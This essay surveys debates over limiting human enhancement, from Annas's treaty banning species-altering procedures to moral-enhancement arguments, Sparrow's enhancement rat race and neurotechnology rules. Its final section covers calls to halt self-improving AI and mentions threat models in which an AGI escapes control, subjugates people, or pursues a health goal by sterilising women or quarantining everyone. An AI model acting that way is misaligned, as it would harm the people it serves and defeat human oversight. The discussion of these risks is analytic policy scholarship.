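- **Article 4** creates a conference of the member countries and a secretariat to oversee the convention.
- **Article 5** forbids reservations, the exemptions that countries often claim for themselves when they join a treaty.
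- **Article 6** defines the technical terms.

Alongside the articles, Annas and colleagues wanted international law to recognize two new crimes: starting a pregnancy to create a human clone, and starting one with a genetically altered embryo. They hoped the International Criminal Court would eventually try such cases, but thought establishing the crimes was more urgent than choosing a court.

They admitted that monitoring and enforcement were perhaps the hardest part, and left the details for later. The monitoring body would enforce the bans by "announcing and denouncing potential violators", and national courts would punish violators. Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic enhancement, had objected that such a treaty could not work because every country would profit by breaking it and capturing the market. The draft contains little to deter a government from doing so.

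Article 1 also makes no exception for disease. It would prohibit doctors from removing the mutation that causes sickle cell anaemia or adding genes for higher intelligence. The argument about a new species does not support banning the repair, since the child would have a version of the gene that most people already have. Annas and colleagues were cautious because genes interact in complex ways and a change might harm the child or later descendants. This is again the argument from safety, which would no longer apply if the technique became reliable.

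### Why the ban begins at pregnancy

The convention would let scientists clone or modify an embryo in a dish if their own country allowed it, but would make it a crime to try to turn that embryo into a child. Annas and colleagues drew the line there for legal and political reasons.

Laws aimed at laboratory work had loopholes. Several American states had banned research on embryos, but the method that produced Dolly the sheep begins with an egg. By the time there is an embryo, the experimental part is over, and a doctor can transfer the embryo to a woman by the standard IVF procedure. Other countries had banned creating a genetically "identical" person, but a clone usually differs slightly from the original because a little of its DNA comes from the woman who supplied the egg.

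Britain's 1990 law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, so in November 2001 a judge ruled that it did not cover cloned embryos. Within about two weeks, Parliament responded by making it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation. A higher court later reversed the ruling, but the emergency law had already targeted the same step as the convention. Targeting that step has the advantage that lawyers do not have to agree on what an embryo is or when research ends.

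The political reason was that most governments wanted to ban reproductive cloning but disagreed about cloning for research. About 80 countries attended the first United Nations meeting on a cloning treaty in February 2002, and nearly all supported a ban on reproductive cloning. The United States would support a treaty only if it also banned cloning for research, which many Americans opposed for the same reasons they opposed abortion. Annas and colleagues thought the two questions would probably have to be separated for any treaty to pass, and the negotiations later failed.

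Starting the ban at pregnancy also fits the argument about the species, because an embryo that never leaves the laboratory has no descendants. But it lets researchers perfect every step except the last, which any fertility clinic can perform. The lawyers accepted that research could lead to reproduction in this way. For cloning, they suggested requiring a federal panel to approve each research project and banning the sale of human eggs and the freezing of cloned embryos, so that nobody could build up a stock.

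The transfer of a modified embryo is a clearer trigger than most proposals for AI have, because a doctor either does it or does not. But the transfer is a private medical procedure, and an inspector might learn of it only after the child was born, if at all.

### Human nature and the designed child

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on President George W. Bush's bioethics council, gave a different reason for thinking that enhancement threatens equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that rights depend on human nature. He thought that people's ideas of right and wrong come from their natural desires and purposes, which have stayed stable enough to limit what kinds of politics can succeed. In his view, communism failed partly because it asked people to care as much about humanity in general as about their families. He also thought that political equality rests on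 a fact, which Thomas Jefferson expressed by saying that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, nor a few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama feared that genetic engineering could make this false. If rich parents could raise the intelligence of all their descendants, he expected "a full-scale class war".

Fukuyama wanted a narrower ban than the lawyers' convention. In a magazine article, *Gene Regime* (Fukuyama, 2002), he called for an outright ban on reproductive cloning but considered attempts to ban wide areas of future technology "misguided and unrealistic". He wanted national regulation first and international agreement later, since countries cannot harmonise rules they do not have. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?* describes the new American agency he proposed, which would separate therapy from enhancement and have authority over all research and development,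 including work funded by private companies. Fukuyama answered the objection that research would simply move abroad by saying that people still commit murder, yet nobody concludes that murder should be legal. A law review essay, *Toward a More Communitarian Future?*, found his warning compelling but his plan for governing the technology less so.

He did not extend the argument to machines. He considered self-copying nanotechnology, which had alarmed Joy, one of the easier threats to handle, because people take precautions against a machine that is obviously likely to kill them. He also thought information technology did relatively little harm and needed little regulation.

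The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that people can treat each other as equals only if no one permanently depends on anyone else. Children depend on their parents, but they grow up and can challenge and reject the way they were raised. A child whose parents chose her genes to suit their own preferences cannot challenge her genes in this way, and she can never design her parents in turn. When she learns what they did, she may feel that someone else is a co-author of her life and doubt that she is anyone's equal. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since a doctor can reasonably assume that the future patient would consent.

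The harm Habermas described would occur in the designed person's mind; he did not think that genes fix a person's fate. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked why a designer's choice should trouble a person more than chance and the parents' choice of each other, since everyone's genes come from somewhere. Habermas replied that a designed person, unlike someone whose genes came by chance, has someone to hold to account. She can demand to know why her parents gave her a talent for mathematics when she wanted to be an athlete.

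Critics also argued that parents who drill a small child in tennis or the violin may shape the child's life just as permanently. Habermas answered that if such training really is irreversible, it is wrong for the same reason. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that anyone would object in hindsight to a better memory or more intelligence. Habermas thought that parents could not know this, because being unable to forget can be a curse.

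These are fair replies, but the argument still depends on a prediction about how designed people would feel, and no such people existed yet. Habermas conceded that they might not mind having been designed and might get used to it. Even if his argument is right, it covers parents who enhance their children but not adults who enhance themselves.

The lawyers would have let a world body permit changes to the species, but Habermas thought that no vote could make enhancement legitimate. If the majority imposed particular improvements, it would violate citizens' freedom to live as they choose. If it merely allowed them, parents would still be making a one-sided choice for someone else.

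### Do rights depend on belonging to one species?

Annas and colleagues needed to link the human genome to human rights, but their own text makes the link look weak. They quoted Daniel Lev of Human Rights Watch, who based universal rights on the fact that people everywhere can feel pain, hunger and "a hundred kinds of deprivation". A genetically modified person could presumably feel all of these. Annas and colleagues also expressed concern in the convention's preamble that such people might be "deprived of their human rights", which assumes they would have such rights.

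Fukuyama has a similar difficulty. According to a review in The Christian Century, the human essence that he calls "Factor X" consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. The reviewer found this list thin and asked about faith, hope and love. An enhanced person might have everything on either list, which is a larger problem for a ban. Fukuyama himself set out the objection that human nature is a poor guide to what is just, because it is an accident of evolution and will keep changing anyway.

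He had an answer in an earlier essay, *Natural Rights and Human History*, where he argued that any serious account of rights has to say what human beings are for, and that this almost always requires an idea of human nature. In the book he added that human traits form a whole, so removing sadness or aggression might unintentionally remove something people value, such as creativity or ambition. This is a good reason to be careful about particular changes, but it does not show that a changed person would lack rights.

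The defenders' better reply is political. Whatever rights rest on in theory, people have tended to respect the rights of those they recognise as like themselves. In a talk about his book, Fukuyama recalled that in 1776 American law denied political rights to women and Black people because white men thought them less than fully human. Rights spread, he said, as people came to see that this was false. If some groups really did differ in their inherited abilities, it would be harder to argue against excluding some of them from political rights.

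But the same history can support the opposite conclusion. Slaveholders and the people they enslaved belonged to one species, but this did not protect the enslaved until people fought for equal treatment. People already differ greatly in intelligence and strength, and democracies do not give more votes to more intelligent people. So equal rights seem to depend less on equal abilities than Fukuyama supposed, at least within the current range of abilities. Whether much greater enhancement could create beings of higher moral status is a separate dispute.

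Protecting people from persecution by ensuring that they are never born is also uncomfortable, since few would accept this as a way of dealing with prejudice against an existing minority. The lawyers could answer that the modified people might be the persecutors, and that a ban takes nothing from anyone who already exists. But their scenario requires a large and fairly separate group. Even a thousand modified children would grow up among everyone else and could have children with them. A biological subspecies would take many generations of separate breeding to form, although a rich class that married among itself could cause political trouble much sooner.

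The argument therefore works better as a warning about inequality than as a claim about where rights come from. As a warning, it supports limits on expensive enhancements that families could pass on, but gives no reason to forbid a cure.

### Does precaution count against the ban too?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, attacked the precautionary principle, on which the reversed burden of proof depends. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth had urged something like this version on the Senate in testimony about cloning and genetic modification. Sunstein did not object to weak versions, such as the one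 in the Rio Declaration, and he agreed that even a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves serious attention.

Sunstein objected that regulation also creates risks. If a possible risk is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid banning that activity, so the principle prohibits everything, including doing nothing. He thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value gains of the same size, and they tend to believe nature is benign.

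Both habits could affect how people judge heritable editing. People would see it as a scandal if a doctor's edit harmed a child, but as ordinary bad luck if a child were born with a disease that editing might have prevented. Under the strict principle, the two children count equally.

Defenders of this particular ban can reply that it would do little harm. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Towards an International Ethical, Social and Political Accord on Human Cloning* (2002) argued that bans on the most dangerous techniques "need not impede" useful medicine. For most families that is probably right. If both parents carry one copy of the sickle cell gene, about three in four of their embryos will not develop the disease, and a clinic can test for those. If both parents have the disease, every embryo will have it too, and testing cannot help. Annas and colleagues acknowledged that such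 a couple might have a strong claim in an American court, but answered that the procedure might fail or do harm, and that the child might have some other disease.

The treaty's defenders also have a strong argument for waiting, because a mistaken ban is easier to reverse than a mistaken approval. If a government bans a safe technique, it can lift the ban later, and people lose the benefits only until then, though families who miss a cure would not get those years back. If it permits a dangerous technique, later generations may inherit the damage.

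The lawyers' version of the principle was also milder than the one Sunstein attacked. They quoted the 1998 Wingspread statement, as he did, but added in brackets that proponents should have to show that an activity is "more likely to be beneficial than harmful". That test requires comparing the risks on both sides and does not automatically condemn inaction. Sunstein himself remarked that everything depends on what those who bear the burden have to show.

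The convention does not include this test. It has no expiry date, no procedure for lifting the ban and no body to judge the evidence, although its members could presumably amend it. Annas and colleagues distrusted temporary bans because several were about to run out with nothing to replace them. That same year, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a middle course, a legal ban on reproductive cloning with a scientific review within five years. The ban would be reconsidered only if cloning then looked safe and effective and a broad national debate favoured taking another look. Under similar conditions, proponents of heritable editing would still have had to wait, but they would have known what they had to prove.

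## Limits on enhancing human intelligence

The species treaty would not have covered a pill that improves memory or an implant that speeds up learning. Some philosophers think such enhancements also need limits, even if they are safe and help the people who use them. These philosophers worry that the enhancements could harm other people, or the users themselves once better ones become available.

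### Cleverer people and deadlier weapons

In 2008 Ingmar Persson of Gothenburg University and Julian Savulescu of Oxford published *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. Savulescu had argued that society has a moral obligation to provide enhancements that make people's lives better, but here he and Persson warned about cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that improve abilities such as memory and learning. They thought it would speed up science, which would give more people the means of mass destruction.

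The British bioethicist John Harris set out their argument in order to attack it. As Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, reports it, there are five claims:

- It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
- As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would hasten this.
- In a population as large as the world's, a few people are bound to want to, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
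- Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and will not be soon.
- Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement aggravates this until effective moral enhancement arrives.

Moral enhancement is the use of biomedical means to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice.

Harris called the first claim absurd. In December 2009 an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board, which took no longer than a mass shooting. Vaccines, once developed, also save lives as fast as guns end them.

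Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that Schuringa could save the plane only because someone else had brought a bomb. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. A life also depends on many conditions. Removing any one of them ends it, whereas a rescuer secures only one, and the person may die of something else next week. At the extreme, somebody might make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which Persson and Savulescu call "ultimate harm", but nobody could guarantee that it will continue for ever.

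The bioethicists seem right about the extreme case, but the danger also depends on how fast defences catch up with weapons. Their Ebola example is now out of date. When they wrote, the vaccine in development had to reach a patient within half an hour of exposure, but doctors have had a licensed Ebola vaccine since 2019.

Persson and Savulescu explained the moral side of the problem at greater length in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argued that people's sympathies still suit the conditions in which they evolved, when they lived in small groups where everyone knew each other and their tools affected only their surroundings. People can also cause harm without intending to. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, includes climate change and antibiotic resistance among the dangers because they come from people's reluctance to change their habits.

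In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu say that morality has improved very little compared with technology since Confucius and Socrates, despite all the moral education in between. But they also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's figure that two billion people would have died in the wars of the twentieth century, instead of 100 million, if those wars had killed the same share of people as the wars of a typical tribal society. That is a large improvement, and it happened without drugs. They answer that fewer wars are little comfort when a single one could now wipe out all life.

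### How the risk grows with numbers

The second and third claims have a simple mathematical form. Suppose that N people can cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, a thousand such people produce a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, and a million produce a risk of about 63 per cent. Nobody knows p, so these figures only illustrate how a risk that is negligible for one person can become very large across many people.

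In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), Sotos, a doctor with the California National Guard, used the same reasoning to estimate how long a civilisation might survive once many of its members could destroy it. To get a rough figure for how many people that might be, he counted those who had published at least five scientific articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. He assumed that someone would eventually discover a way to end civilisation with such techniques, not that these people could already do so. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year, civilisation would have an even chance of ending within 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021).

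In another example from the same paper, with only 2,755 people or organisations, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the corresponding time is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15 per cent chance instead, the time falls to 4.2 years. The average person's morals hardly matter in this case, because almost all the risk comes from that one person or organisation.

The formula assumes that people act independently, as Sotos says his own version does, but in practice they do not. Attackers may need one another's help, and a police force that stops one plot may learn how to stop the next. If dangerous people act in groups, the chance that at least one acts is lower for the same p. Sotos also assumes that the weapon always works, and he notes that good defences would reduce N, because N excludes anyone whose weapon no longer works.

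The same arithmetic shows how effective moral enhancement would have to be to do what Persson and Savulescu want. If a drug halved p for each of the million people, the yearly risk would fall from 63 to about 39 per cent. To lower the risk to the smaller group's 0.1 per cent, the drug would have to divide p by a thousand.

Keeping N small looks more promising, and this is the best argument for limiting cognitive enhancement. But N can also grow through ordinary education or AI, which Persson and Savulescu themselves listed among the technologies that might give millions of people the power to destroy. A law against memory pills would not stop an AI system from increasing N by giving novices an expert's skill, because this doesn't require enhancing anybody.

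### Whether to wait

Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper reads like a request for delay. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, quote it as saying there is reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future". Persson and Savulescu also compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. They thought it would be "almost crazy" to buy a ticket, because people in rich countries already live well and have little to gain.

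Elizabeth Fenton, then at Harvard, objected in *The perils of failing to enhance* that a great many people do not live well. Fenton argued that those who suffer from disease, disability or failed crops could gain a great deal from faster science, which would make the prize in the lottery much bigger. Staying out of the lottery is also risky, since cleverer scientists might solve problems that threaten survival, such as climate change.

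Fenton's other objection was harder to answer. Persson and Savulescu wanted biological moral enhancement urgently but admitted that it would take major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might well provide. If governments slow the science because it is dangerous, they also slow the only remedy that Persson and Savulescu thought adequate.

Harris added that delay itself does harm, because people die every day of causes that faster research might have prevented. He also cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who feared "global village idiots" as well as villains. A careless scientist could accidentally start an epidemic. Making people kinder would not prevent that, but making them cleverer might. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese later turned Harris's point about delay into a version of Fenton's argument, arguing that the proposal also threatens the development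 of moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu responded that they had never asked anyone to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and that doing so would hardly be coherent, for the reason Fenton gave. They had said only that progress was worse in one respect, not on balance. They asked why science could not pursue both kinds of enhancement, with cognitive enhancement speeding up research, including research into moral enhancement. They agreed with Harris that incompetence could be as dangerous as malice, and said that moral enhancement was necessary but not sufficient.

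This leaves little of the limit. The 2008 paper could reasonably be read as setting a rule of "not yet", but by 2011 the proposal was to spend part of the research budget differently. Persson and Savulescu (2011) were still pessimistic, however. In *The turn for ultimate harm*, they answered Fenton by speculating that technological progress had become bad on balance about half a century earlier, when it first made ultimate harm possible, and would stay so until people could handle it responsibly. *The current debate* finds their reply largely successful but objects that it did not address her point about the science that moral enhancement needs. Persson and Savulescu accept that point in their answer to Harris.

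Carter and Gordon, two philosophers at Edinburgh, doubted that a government could promote moral enhancement while restraining cognitive enhancement. They held that cognitive enhancement aims at a good intellectual life, which takes more than knowledge. They imagined Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he knows more facts than most people but can no longer manage his friendships or make sensible decisions. He has gained knowledge but not wisdom, which includes knowing how to live well. Carter and Gordon therefore argued that real cognitive enhancement is partly moral, and so less risky than Persson and Savulescu supposed.

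Manufacturers are likely to offer products that improve memory or keep people awake. Even if a regulator accepts that these are not real cognitive enhancement because they do not make anyone wise, the products could still help somebody design a pathogen. Carter and Gordon do not claim that making people cleverer is enough to make them good.

### Whether moral enhancement could be compulsory

If the danger comes from a few people, they most need moral enhancement and are probably the least likely to ask for it. Persson and Savulescu therefore concluded in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water".

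In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) regard compulsory moral enhancement as a step towards totalitarianism. They think freedom is so central to being human that a state that took it away to save the species would already have done some of the harm it was trying to prevent. They see three possible futures: extinction, a totalitarian state that prevents extinction by watching everyone closely, and a population that has chosen to become more moral. They prefer the third and would make enhancement voluntary.

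Their main example is the "God machine", an imaginary device that Persson and Savulescu described in 2012. It would read people's thoughts and, when someone was about to do something terrible, remove the wish to do it. Rakić and Ćirković say "police machine" would be a better name and ask who would control it. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) argue that people would keep a great deal of freedom because the device would step in only to stop atrocities, and that preventing harm to the victims justifies taking away the rest.

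Harris had raised a related worry about moral enhancement in general. He wrote that there is no virtue in doing what one must, so people need to be free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answered that a morally enhanced person would be like someone who is already good. Such a person finds cruelty unthinkable and acts for reasons, and nobody considers them less free. This reply works well for someone who chooses the treatment, but it applies less clearly to someone who refuses and is given it anyway.

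Persson and Savulescu have softened their view of compulsion. Their later writings take no firm position on it, as Rakić and Ćirković note, though Persson and Savulescu have continued to argue that some involuntary restrictions on freedom do people good.

Gibson proposed a compromise based on herd immunity, in which a vaccine protects even unvaccinated people because a disease stops spreading once enough others are immune. Violent and selfish behaviour also spreads from person to person, so Gibson argues that voluntary moral enhancement could reduce it even among people who refuse, as long as enough others accept. That might help with a problem like climate change, which depends on how most people behave. It would help much less with the one person in 2,755 who has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, because herd immunity works by interrupting spread and that person can act alone.

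Compulsory moral enhancement would have to reach every country, including the governments that own nuclear weapons. Any programme of moral enhancement would also need a treatment to administer. Ethicists have discussed the hormone oxytocin, certain antidepressants and the blood-pressure drug propranolol, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* plans a review of the arguments about psychedelics, a newer candidate. In *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu themselves called moral enhancement worthy of the name "practically impossible at present". Ten years later, in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, Kudlek (2022) still found no agreement on any important aspect of it, including what it ought to achieve. Making cognitive enhancement wait for moral enhancement would therefore in effect ban it indefinitely.

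### Beings who count for more than people

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, feared instead that radically enhanced people might sacrifice ordinary ones and be right to do so. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, he calls these beings "post-persons". Moral status is how much a being counts in its own right compared with others. Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a sheep, and Agar thinks a being could have a higher status than a person.

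The usual view, which Agar takes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, is that nothing could have a higher moral status than a person. A being is a person if it passes a threshold, such as being able to reason about what to do and to hold others to account. A sheep with a human mind would pass it. Someone who already has a human mind gains no further status by becoming more intelligent, which explains why a brilliant person and a dull one have the same rights.

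Agar replies that there may be another threshold higher up. A language school might sort its students into beginner, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students can differ quite a lot and still belong in the same class, but a student who improves enough will move up. All existing people could likewise belong to one class that isn't the highest.

Agar then has to say what a higher status would involve, given that persons already have rights that others may not violate. He borrows an answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks these rights come in degrees. Most people would accept the deaths of a few workers at a nuclear plant if that were the only way to stop it from destroying a town. But it might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person even to save that many ordinary lives.

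Buchanan's strongest objection is that nobody can describe the ability that would put someone in the higher class. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if status depends on a way of thinking, anyone who fully understood the higher way would be capable of it and would already be a post-person. He concludes that people should be ready to defer to cleverer beings on the subject. Agar finds it absurd that 0.999…, with endless nines, equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do.

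That explains why people might fail to recognise a higher status, but it gives them no reason to believe in one. To support that belief, Agar relies on a pattern, which Rakić and Ćirković summarise. People may feed carrots to rabbits, because carrots have no moral status and rabbits have some. Many also think that scientists may experiment on monkeys to find treatments for people. At each step it is permissible to sacrifice the lower for the higher, so post-persons would presumably be permitted to sacrifice people. However, the pattern has very few steps, and it was drawn up by humans, who ranked themselves highest.

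Agar argues for a limit on enhancement because post-persons would have needs that took precedence over everyone else's. He holds that nobody has a duty to create such beings, and that a post-person who never exists has no needs to neglect. He concludes that people should avoid actions that risk creating them.

Persson accepted that post-persons were possible but rejected Agar's conclusion. In *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013), he accused Agar of favouring ordinary persons. He argued that if post-persons do matter more, a fair assessment must include what is good for them, and that Agar looked mostly at what ordinary people stood to lose.

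Rakić and Ćirković go further, arguing that there is a duty to create post-persons, provided their morality is enhanced as well as their intelligence. They argue that such beings would be unlikely to harm the species that made them, since even ordinary people have scruples about wiping out animals. If post-persons did decide to destroy humanity, they would be justified, on this view, because their moral judgement is by definition better. This argument will reassure few people, and it assumes that enhancement produces good character along with intelligence. The difficulty in the previous dispute was that nobody knows how to produce good character.

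A legislator who agreed with Agar would want to allow modest enhancement and forbid radical enhancement. Agar holds that no ordinary person can say where the second threshold is, but he accepts that all existing people are equals, however much their abilities differ. On his view, a limit at the top of the present human range would therefore be safe, and psychologists could try to measure where that is.

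### The enhanced rat race

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who also thought post-persons undesirable, proposed a reason for limits that does not depend on murderers or moral status. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), he asks what would happen if people's brains were like phones, with a better one coming out a few months after you buy yours.

A phone's owner can replace it. Sparrow points out that many of the most powerful enhancements would be impossible to replace:

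- Parents who select or alter an embryo can do so only once for each child, with whatever technology exists at the time.
- Brain implants may work best in small children, whose brains adapt more easily. Doctors already advise fitting deaf infants with hearing implants as early as possible for this reason.
- Surgery on adults can leave scars or remove tissue that a later device would need.
- A family may spend all its savings on the best available treatment and be unable to afford the next one.

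People with such enhancements would start adult life ahead of everyone older, but younger people would soon overtake them. Sparrow thinks that people's peak relative to others, which now lasts twenty or thirty years, might shrink to two or three. They would have to work furiously in their early twenties to prepare for a long decline. They would also feel the decline, because they would be surrounded by people with better enhancements and would know that they could have had the same if they had been born or treated a little later. Enhancements that lengthened life would only prolong the time they spent out of date.

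An example with three cohorts shows how this might make a ban rational. Suppose the cohorts are born five years apart, only embryos can receive the enhancement, and an unenhanced person scores 100 on some scale of ability. Cohort A scores 120, cohort B 140 and cohort C 160. When A's members start work, they are the most able people in the workforce. Five years later B overtakes them, and five years after that C overtakes both. A fourth cohort then overtakes C when it grows up.

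Now give each five years of working life a value. The enhancement itself is worth 1 point, since it is good to have a better memory whatever other people have. Being among the ablest adds 2 points, and being outranked takes away 3. If a career lasts fifteen years, a member of cohort A can expect the following:

| Who has the enhancement | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
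| Only this person | +3 | +3 | +3 | +9 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Everybody except this person | −3 | −3 | −3 | −9 |

Enhancement is the better choice for each person, whatever the others do. Someone who chooses it gets 9 instead of 0 if the others refuse it, and −1 instead of −9 if they accept it. So everyone chooses it and ends up with −1, although a ban would have left them all with 0. Sparrow calls this a collective action problem and argues that a majority who would rather avoid the race may be justified in restricting everyone's access.

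The invented numbers favor the ban, but small changes reverse the result. If the enhancement itself is worth 2 points instead of 1, the third row adds up to +2 and the ban makes everyone worse off. The same row comes to +4 if progress is slower and B arrives after ten years. Sparrow says the argument works only for enhancements that improve quickly, that people cannot update, and that would harm their users more by leaving them behind than they would benefit them directly. People may want such enhancements purely for their own sake and still suffer that harm. He does not claim to have shown that any particular enhancement should be illegal.

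He also assumes that progress stops short of a Singularity, which he doubts will happen. He says that historians and economists seldom predict one, and that believers extrapolate from computer chips while ignoring slower fields such as antibiotics and fusion power. If it did happen, wealth might become so abundant that nobody needed to compete. He intends his limit for the years before a Singularity, or for a future without one.

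People who had fallen behind would still share some of the benefits of other people's intelligence. Cleverer colleagues might cure diseases or make everyone richer, and a government could tax the winners to help the rest. Sparrow admits that people with outdated enhancements might be materially better off than if enhancement had never existed. He doubts that they would feel better off, because beyond a certain point people seem to care more about their position than about their absolute wealth. Much of his case depends on this claim, and he acknowledges that researchers who study income and happiness still disagree about it.

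Sparrow is more confident that governments could enforce a limit. They already decide which research to fund, and most of them forbid some experiments on embryos. Many enhancements would need a surgeon to install them or a pharmacist to supply them, and both can lose their licences. Most proposals to limit AI lack this advantage, because programmers do not need a licence. But a country that acted alone would put its citizens at a disadvantage whenever they competed with enhanced foreigners. Sparrow's argument therefore points towards an international rule, which would have the same enforcement problems as the species treaty.

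### Limits on devices that read and change the brain

The best-known call for such a rule came from the Morningside Group, a group of neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and AI engineers who met at Columbia University in New York in May 2017. It included people from Google and from Kernel, a company that develops brain devices. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and their colleagues published the group's conclusions in *Nature* that November, as *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*.

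Three of the priorities were privacy and consent, people's sense that their actions are their own, and bias. The fourth was augmentation, the use of brain devices to extend the abilities of healthy people. The group expected pressure to adopt such devices, unequal access to them and new kinds of discrimination. It also feared an arms race. Some members had heard staff at American defence and intelligence research agencies discuss plans to enhance the mental abilities of soldiers and analysts.

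Yuste, Goering and their colleagues called for national and international guidelines to limit which augmenting devices people may use and in which settings. Their model was the rules then emerging for human gene editing. They did not say what the limits should be, and admitted that any line would be blurry because the effects of a new device are hard to predict. They worried that outright bans might drive the work underground, and wanted open public debate before countries made laws. They were firmest about military uses, which they wanted strictly regulated, and they said any moratorium would have to be worldwide, under a commission led by the United Nations.

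In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology at a conference in Samarkand. The Recommendation, the first global standard on the subject, includes much of what the Morningside Group said about privacy and consent, and treats data from the brain and nervous system as especially sensitive. It does less about augmentation and sets no limit on how far a device may raise a healthy adult's abilities.

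UNESCO instead focuses on the people and places where it thinks the risk of abuse is greatest. It advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people except as treatment, because their brains are still developing. It also warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity or profile staff, and insists on explicit consent.

The advice about children would help prevent Sparrow's rat race. If implants that raise intelligence work best in a young brain, a country that follows the advice will avoid many of the devices that nobody can later replace. Adults could still buy augmentation, but more often the kind they could update or remove. Officials could also check whether people follow the advice, since a patient's age and diagnosis are easier to establish than the point at which a mind becomes too powerful. However, doctors and parents might stretch the idea of treatment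 to cover healthy children who are slower at school than others.

None of these proposed limits is legally binding. Under UNESCO's constitution, member states had until November 2026 to put the recommendation before their national authorities, but they do not have to turn it into law. The United States, whose military plans had worried the Morningside Group, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

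## A halt to self-improving AI

A law against memory pills or brain implants would not affect self-improving machines, the route to the Singularity that Good described. Since 2023, some doctors, public health experts and campaigners have asked governments to stop work on such machines, in most cases until someone can show that it is safe to continue. By autumn 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills that would make the work a crime.

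### What the doctors asked for

In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (2023), Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues called for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI. The five doctors and public health experts published the paper in the journal *BMJ Global Health*. Two of them held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

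Much of their article is about AI that already existed. They warned that governments and political campaigns could use it to watch and manipulate people, that armies could mass-produce weapons that select their own targets, and that automation could put tens or hundreds of millions of people out of work. They counted unemployment as a medical problem because it is associated with worse health. They wanted regulation to address these dangers, including bans on some types of AI. They reserved the moratorium for self-improving AGI, which might harm or subjugate people, intentionally or not.

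The publisher, BMJ Group, headlined its press release *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, which is broader than the article supports. The halt it describes would end once AI is "properly regulated", but the release does not specify who would judge that.

Federspiel and colleagues based their appeal to other doctors on the precautionary principle. They thought doctors could help because the health professions had changed public opinion about an existential threat before, when IPPNW made "principled, authoritative and evidence-based arguments" about nuclear war (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ*). Those doctors had argued that prevention was the only treatment because hospitals could do almost nothing for the casualties.

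The comparison is weaker on evidence. Doctors had treated survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and could estimate how many burns beds a bombed city would need. They have no comparable experience with self-improving AGI, and their training does not help much in judging whether a machine will escape control. For that they have to rely on computer scientists, who disagree about it.

The moratorium is also stricter than ordinary medical precaution. A drug company can invent what it likes in the laboratory and faces the tightest rules when it wants to give the drug to people. Federspiel and colleagues would stop the development itself. That makes sense if an experiment could itself cause the accident, but it rules out the small early trials that doctors usually use to learn whether something is safe.

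Richard Armitage, a GP and public health academic at the University of Nottingham, had similar fears but asked for less. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025) divides the threat into misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen, and misalignment, in which a machine pursues its goal in ways that people would hate. An AGI told to improve maternal health might sterilise women to prevent pregnancy, and one told to control infections might quarantine everybody.

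Armitage wanted health workers to form a coalition like IPPNW. Its members would study how automation affects mental health and how AI might worsen biological threats, and explain the results to politicians and the public. He also wanted them to press for "governance structures that prioritise human wellbeing", but he did not ask for a moratorium.

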